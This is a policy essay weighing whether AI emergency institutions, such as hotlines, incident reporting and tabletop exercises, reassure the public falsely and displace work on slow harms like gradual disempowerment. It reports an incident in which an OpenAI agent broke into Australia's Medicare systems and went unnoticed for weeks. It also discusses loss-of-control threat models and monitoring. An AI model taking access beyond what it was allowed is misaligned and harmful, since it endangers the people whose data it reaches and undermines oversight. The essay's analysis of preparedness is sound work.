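This is good evidence that an industry may see emergency preparation as a threat to public calm. Officials and companies had told the Japanese public for decades that a severe accident was practically impossible, and visible preparations would have contradicted them. The evidence doesn't prove that the preparations would have caused alarm, because nobody made them and measured the reaction. TEPCO was also motivated by fear of having to shut down its reactors while it improved them.

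In Japan, a lack of preparation helped keep up false reassurance, yet the objection to AI emergency institutions assumes that they are a convenient way to make people relax. Critics who want people to stay alert to the dangers of AI should therefore be wary of opposing a hotline, because a company that wants the public to feel safe might oppose it too.

### Alarms that governments hear

Publishing incidents should raise concern more directly, but concern does not always lead to action. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. This was the strongest alarm available under the international health rules.

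The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response, concluded in 2021 that many governments then waited to see what would happen, and so lost most of February. Some countries acted early, particularly in Asia, where several had experienced earlier outbreaks such as SARS. Others took the threat seriously only when their own hospitals began to fill.

The delay is not evidence of false reassurance, because an emergency declaration is unlikely to make people feel safe, and without this one some governments would probably have waited longer. But the delay does show that a respected body can clearly warn every health ministry in the world and still fail to get most of them to act in time. Governments would find it even easier to put off acting on a warning about a slow harm, because there would be no full hospitals a month later to confirm the danger.

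In AI, the Australian Medicare breach shows how strongly a government can react to an incident that did little damage. The government learned of the June intrusion only in September 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As the title indicates, the government was by then preparing stricter rules.

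No AI emergency institution caused that reaction, because the news came from the company. The delay probably caused much of the anger. With a working notification rule, Australian officials would have heard about the breach within days and could have handled it quietly, and voters might never have become angry. Faster notification could therefore reduce public alarm while improving the response.

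Whether reporting rules alarm the public depends on who can read the reports. California's law exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. A line recording one loss of control at an unnamed company is unlikely to prompt a head of government to speak publicly. There are good reasons for some secrecy, even though it weakens the alarm effect. A detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, and companies might report less if everything became public.

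### Who would lobby for more

A protective body can also create its own supporters. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US Congress required the oil industry to fund a citizens' council for Prince William Sound, with members from local towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native communities. The council has pressed for safer tankers and better spill response for more than thirty years, even through long periods without an accident, because its members live beside the water and would suffer from another spill.

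The council also works on slow harms. Although a disaster led to its creation, Congress told it to monitor the environmental effects of the terminal and its tankers as well as prepare for spills. It has therefore studied problems that no emergency would reveal, such as pollution from routine operations and the risk that tankers bring in invasive species.

The AI bodies that governments have announced lack such a membership. The likely users of the US–China channel are diplomats and security officials, who tend to avoid publicity and have no special reason to worry about welfare claimants. The EU's AI Office is better placed to raise concern because it supervises companies directly and has already demanded more information from OpenAI. Any agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to remind ministers of the danger it handles, but one set up for emergencies would naturally ask for money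 for emergencies rather than slow harms.

### Whether the concern reaches slow harms

An alarm effect answers the objection only if people also become more concerned about slow harms. If a hotline makes people worry more about runaway agents but no more about losing influence over decisions, it could still draw effort away from slow harms.

Some evidence suggests that concern about one danger spreads to others. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, reading about AI catastrophes also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, and in one study of solar geoengineering, people's concern about climate change itself rose slightly. The mobile-phone research suggests a narrower effect. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues note that in the combined results, precautions raised concern about phones and masts but not about electromagnetic fields in general. Wiedemann and Schütz also asked about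 other dangers, such as nuclear power and crime, but they did so before people read the texts, so their experiment could not show whether concern spread to them.

An alarm about something else can make people worry about a slow harm only if they have already heard of that harm. Someone who already suspects that AI is taking decisions away from people might see the Medicare breach as another sign that nobody is in control. Someone who has never had that thought would more likely conclude that AI companies need better security.

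Protect and Survive is an encouraging precedent, because fear of a sudden war brought people into a campaign against the gradual build-up of weapons. But those two concerns were easy to connect, since the weapons being built were the ones that would be used in the war. AI incidents are more loosely connected to the gradual loss of human influence. They do share some causes, such as companies rushing to deploy agents with wide powers, and a rule requiring a person to approve an agent's important actions could help with both.

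The remedies for incidents could even make the slow harm worse. Alarmed governments will demand agents that stay within their instructions and don't break into other people's systems. If developers build them, a welfare agency will have one less reason to keep its caseworkers. The agency's system for drafting rulings on disability appeals never caused an incident, and a stricter safety rule would probably make the minister more comfortable relying on it.

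Wlezien's thermostat model can be used to estimate how much of the alarm about emergencies would have to carry over to slow harms to cancel the false reassurance. In the earlier example, the hotline made people overestimate their protection against slow harms by 15 points, which cut their demand for more protection from 40 to 25. Suppose the hotline also raised the level of protection they wanted against emergencies by 20 points. If a quarter of that increase carried over to slow harms, demand for more protection against them would recover only to 30. Three-quarters would have to carry over to bring it back to 40.

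Fifteen points is probably too high an estimate of the false reassurance, though, given how little people relaxed in the geoengineering and mobile-phone experiments. If the hotline raised perceived protection against slow harms by only 2 points, a tenth of the alarm would cancel it. Nobody has measured the reassurance or the alarm for AI, and the alarm may be small too. It would be easier to make some of the concern carry over on purpose, for example by giving an AI emergency body the duty Congress gave the Alaskan council, to monitor what happens when nothing has gone wrong.

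## Weighing lost effort against the benefit in a crisis

Even if an AI emergency institution draws effort away from slow harms, governments may still be right to build it. The objection's fifth step holds only if the lost work on slow harms would have prevented more damage than the institution prevents in emergencies.

### The case for emergency institutions

An AI emergency could develop faster than officials can organize themselves. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the warning signs that an AI system is escaping human control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment may fail if the system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. Officials could therefore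 lose their best chance to stop it while they are still deciding who is responsible for doing so.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three rehearsals in which senior officials ran into this problem. Groups of 15 to 20 officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. They spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem, and had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The officials wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. No group played the exercise with thresholds in place, so it is unclear how much time they would have saved.

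The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of what faster notification can achieve. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's agent broke in on June 19. The company's security team had documented the incident by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days later.

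A staffed contact point could have saved most of those nine days, and a strict reporting deadline could have saved most of the 29 days before them. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days much, because OpenAI apparently didn't yet know what its agent had done. An emergency institution could therefore have removed about 38 of the 92 days.

Companies are unlikely to fill this gap themselves. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that their safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, regulators and infrastructure operators would work together after one. Each company would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit, so all of them do too little. Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most overall, but argues that additional effort may now achieve more if it goes towards preparing for failures.

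*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rivalry between states makes binding international rules on AI almost impossible in normal times. In its view, a crisis could briefly make such rules possible, and governments with drafts and institutions ready would then shape them. Its example of a useful draft is the one behind the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. That American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it.

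The Kigali case shows the value of a finished draft, but no sudden disaster preceded it. The 2008 financial crisis is better evidence about crises. Governments could respond through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and major banking reforms followed. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganized its cyber defenses afterwards, but little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared plan.

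COVID-19 shows that having an institution isn't enough, because the World Health Organization existed but couldn't enforce anything. These few cases can't establish how often preparation changes the outcome. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree on rules before a crisis.

People who worry about slow harms could also use the opening a crisis creates. The Medicare breach, for example, led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. Ministers who write laws in a hurry will probably use whatever drafts they have, so if experts have drafted only rules about incidents, the law will probably cover only incidents. Someone who has already drafted a rule on keeping trained caseworkers has a chance of getting it included.

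### A break-even test

Whether the benefit in emergencies is worth the lost work depends on five quantities:

- a is the expected loss from AI emergencies without the institution.
- r is the share of that loss that the institution prevents.
- s is the expected loss from slow harms if nobody worked on them.
- e is the share of that loss that present work prevents.
- d is the share of that work's benefit that disappears because of the institution.

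The institution does net harm if

s × e × d > a × r

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 100 and r = 0.1, so the institution prevents 10 units of loss. With s = 200 and e = 0.2, current work on slow harms prevents 40 units. The institution does net harm only if it displaces more than 10/40, or 25 percent, of that work. If it displaced 10 percent, slow harms would cause 4 more units of loss, while the institution would prevent 10.

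The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Loss the institution prevents | Loss that present work on slow harms prevents | Displacement needed for net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | More than 25% |
| The institution prevents only 1% of emergency losses | 1 | 40 | More than 2.5% |
| Present work prevents only 2% of slow losses | 10 | 4 | Impossible |
| Slow losses are a tenth of emergency losses | 10 | 2 | Impossible |
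| Slow losses are ten times emergency losses | 10 | 200 | More than 5% |
| The institution's monitoring also prevents 2% of slow losses | 14 | 40 | More than 35% |

The second row is the most worrying for a hotline, because the people who answer it may need many capabilities at once. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates 13 government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would defeat the response. These are the research team's own preliminary ratings. But if they are roughly right, a hotline without the other capabilities might prevent so little harm that even a slight loss of work on slow harms would outweigh the benefit.

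The third row may be closest to the present. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, says the best interventions are unclear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the loss of control until they have ceded authority, and calls for more exploratory research. Displacing present work can't do much harm if that work prevents very little.

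The institution might also stop the work from growing, which makes that result less reassuring. In that case, e should be the share of slow losses that the work would have prevented if the institution did not exist. If that share would have risen to 20 percent over the next decade, the threshold for that later period is again 25 percent, even though there is little work to displace today.

People also disagree widely about s. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the theory, guesses that catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The fourth row shows the result if the losses differ by the same factor. This comparison is rough because an emergency institution would address only some of those other catastrophes, and s also includes partial losses of influence that fall short of catastrophe.

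If the alarm effect is stronger than the reassurance, d is negative. If d were −0.1, the institution would add 4 units of protection against slow harms to the 10 it saves in emergencies. The fifth step would then fail regardless of the other numbers.

The last row depends on giving the institution a wider job. The US think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the federal government build the capacity to detect emerging AI risks as well as respond to incidents. The two jobs may overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. Analysts watching for this gradual change would also notice some slow harms.

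The test compares the institution only with having no institution. A government with a fixed budget should also ask whether the same money would prevent more harm if spent on testing AI models before release. Nobody can estimate a or s precisely, so the test is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling the question. For example, one critic may expect a hotline to fail when someone calls, while another may expect it to work but think slow harms are far worse.

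### Why survey results can't supply d

In the green-default experiments, support for a carbon tax fell by 8 to 19 percentage points when people could choose a cheaper measure or had already considered one. These figures measure how many people favor a policy, not how much protection disappears (d), so they don't show that a hotline would displace 8 to 19 percent of the work on slow harms.

A fall in support can leave that protection unchanged or reduce it greatly. If support for the law on caseworkers fell from 75 to 60 percent in a referendum, the law would still pass and d would be zero. A fall from 55 to 40 percent would defeat the law and eliminate all of its expected benefit. Much of the current work on slow harms doesn't depend on such votes. A researcher with a three-year grant will probably carry on whatever the public thinks of a hotline. The experiments also measured opinion soon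 after people had read about the policies, while displacement would happen over years.

Displacement can also be large when support doesn't fall, as when a ministry moves its specialists to an incident desk.

To estimate d, researchers would have to track the work itself, for example by counting filled posts, research spending, hearings and bills. They could compare governments that set up emergency institutions in different years, as Cohen and Einav did with seat-belt laws. A first study could compare California, New York and Illinois, which have reporting laws, with other states, but with only three such states it could detect only a large effect.

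### Saying what the institution doesn't cover

The easiest way to limit false reassurance is to state in the announcement that the institution doesn't deal with slow harms. This would keep people from concluding that AI risk is handled, which is the second step of the objection. The best evidence for this approach is that support for a carbon tax recovered when people learned how little the green default would do.

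But those people had to read the correction, while most people who hear about a hotline will see only a headline. So the name may matter more than the text, and "AI Incident Line" would suggest much less than "Super Intelligence Dialogue". An accurate announcement costs almost no money, but ministers would have to give up some of the credit. Such an announcement also wouldn't stop a ministry from moving its specialists.

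### Publishing exercise results

Publishing the results of exercises could also block the second step, by showing people how well the institution works. But this would mainly correct their confidence about emergencies, and a good result might make them more relaxed about everything else. Nobody appears to have tested how the public reacts to such results. Shamir and colleagues published a summary of what went wrong in their exercises, but it combines the three countries and does not identify which was worst prepared.

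The main drawback of publication is that detailed results could help attackers. Officials who expect publication may also choose easier scenarios. As a compromise, Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and agencies file what they would do in a set of scenarios. The public could read the scenarios, but only the coordinating authority and others involved would see the responses. This would protect the plans, but the public would still not know whether they were good.

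Exercises can also miss slow harms from the start. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and when to intervene. This is sensible in crisis planning, but the choice of scenarios determines what governments prepare for. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list in that direction.

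An exercise on slow harms could run without a trigger. The organizers could show officials six years of figures from the invented welfare agency, one year at a time, and record when the officials decide to step in.

### Reviewing patterns as well as single incidents

Reporting rules could also count related cases together. Institutions would then do some good against slow harms, which weakens the fifth step. People who assumed these harms were covered would also be less mistaken. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried this on ten incidents, using eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response.

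Two harms qualified only because the criteria grouped many small cases. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

This demonstration is promising but small. The same team wrote the criteria and judged the incidents. Neither harm reached the required severity in any single category when the team applied its scale's numerical definitions. The scale has no good category for distress or loss of dignity.

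Grouping also works badly for a harm that never stops, because the harm would set off the alarm either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses and escalate when they exceed an agreed limit. An AI regulator could act when a harm became more common than usual.

The choice of limit matters a great deal for slow harms. Suppose the welfare agency's caseworkers catch 90 percent of deliberately wrong drafts in the first year, and the rate then falls by five percentage points a year. A rule that requires a fall of more than ten points in one year would never trigger, but a fixed minimum of 80 percent would trigger in the fourth year. Gomez and colleagues allow for fixed thresholds and sustained trends as well as sudden jumps, so their proposal could detect this decline if regulators chose the right measure.

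But the regulator would already have to be measuring human oversight. The agency's rulings are correct, so there are no harmful incidents to group. Pattern review therefore suits harms such as psychological distress better than it suits gradual disempowerment. Covering gradual disempowerment would require separate measures of how much influence people still have, which Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing.

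Pattern review also takes a lot of work. Developers would have to agree on definitions and supply data continuously, and regulators would have to combine data from several companies while protecting users' privacy. Even then, it wouldn't be enough to catch some harms. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems. Pattern review could also create new false reassurance, because people may assume that a body that reviews patterns covers everything.

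### Protecting prevention budgets

A separate budget for slow harms would block the fourth step, in which work on those harms falls, and could do so even if people were still falsely reassured. The US Forest Service is an example of what can happen without such protection. Firefighting grew from 16 percent of its budget in 1995 to 42 percent about two decades later, according to the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the service. The department also reported that non-fire staff fell by 39 percent, from about 18,000 in 1998 to fewer than 11,000 in 2015.

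When a bad season used up its firefighting money, the US Forest Service could take funds from its other work, a practice that its report *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations* calls "fire borrowing". The cuts affected efforts to keep forests healthy and reduce the risk of fire, which could have made later emergencies smaller. From 2020, Congress gave the service access to extra money in bad fire years, to reduce the need for borrowing.

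None of this required anyone to believe that the forests were safe. But the pressure came from worsening fires, not from a new institution, and a hotline costs far less than fighting fires across a continent. The case shows how emergency spending can displace prevention when the two share a budget, but not how much prevention an AI hotline would displace. Sahoo's simulations of protected budgets add little, because they assume the decline in expertise.

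If the money is protected, officials in a real emergency would have funds they couldn't use, and a legislature might reasonably refuse to accept that. Protecting the money also wouldn't protect the work if the ministry could still lend its specialists to the incident desk. A stronger rule would protect their posts too, and require the ministry to replace anyone who is away for more than a few months. The ministry would then need to hire new staff for the hotline. If it couldn't find them, it would have to run the hotline for fewer hours or ask the legislature for permission to move the specialists.
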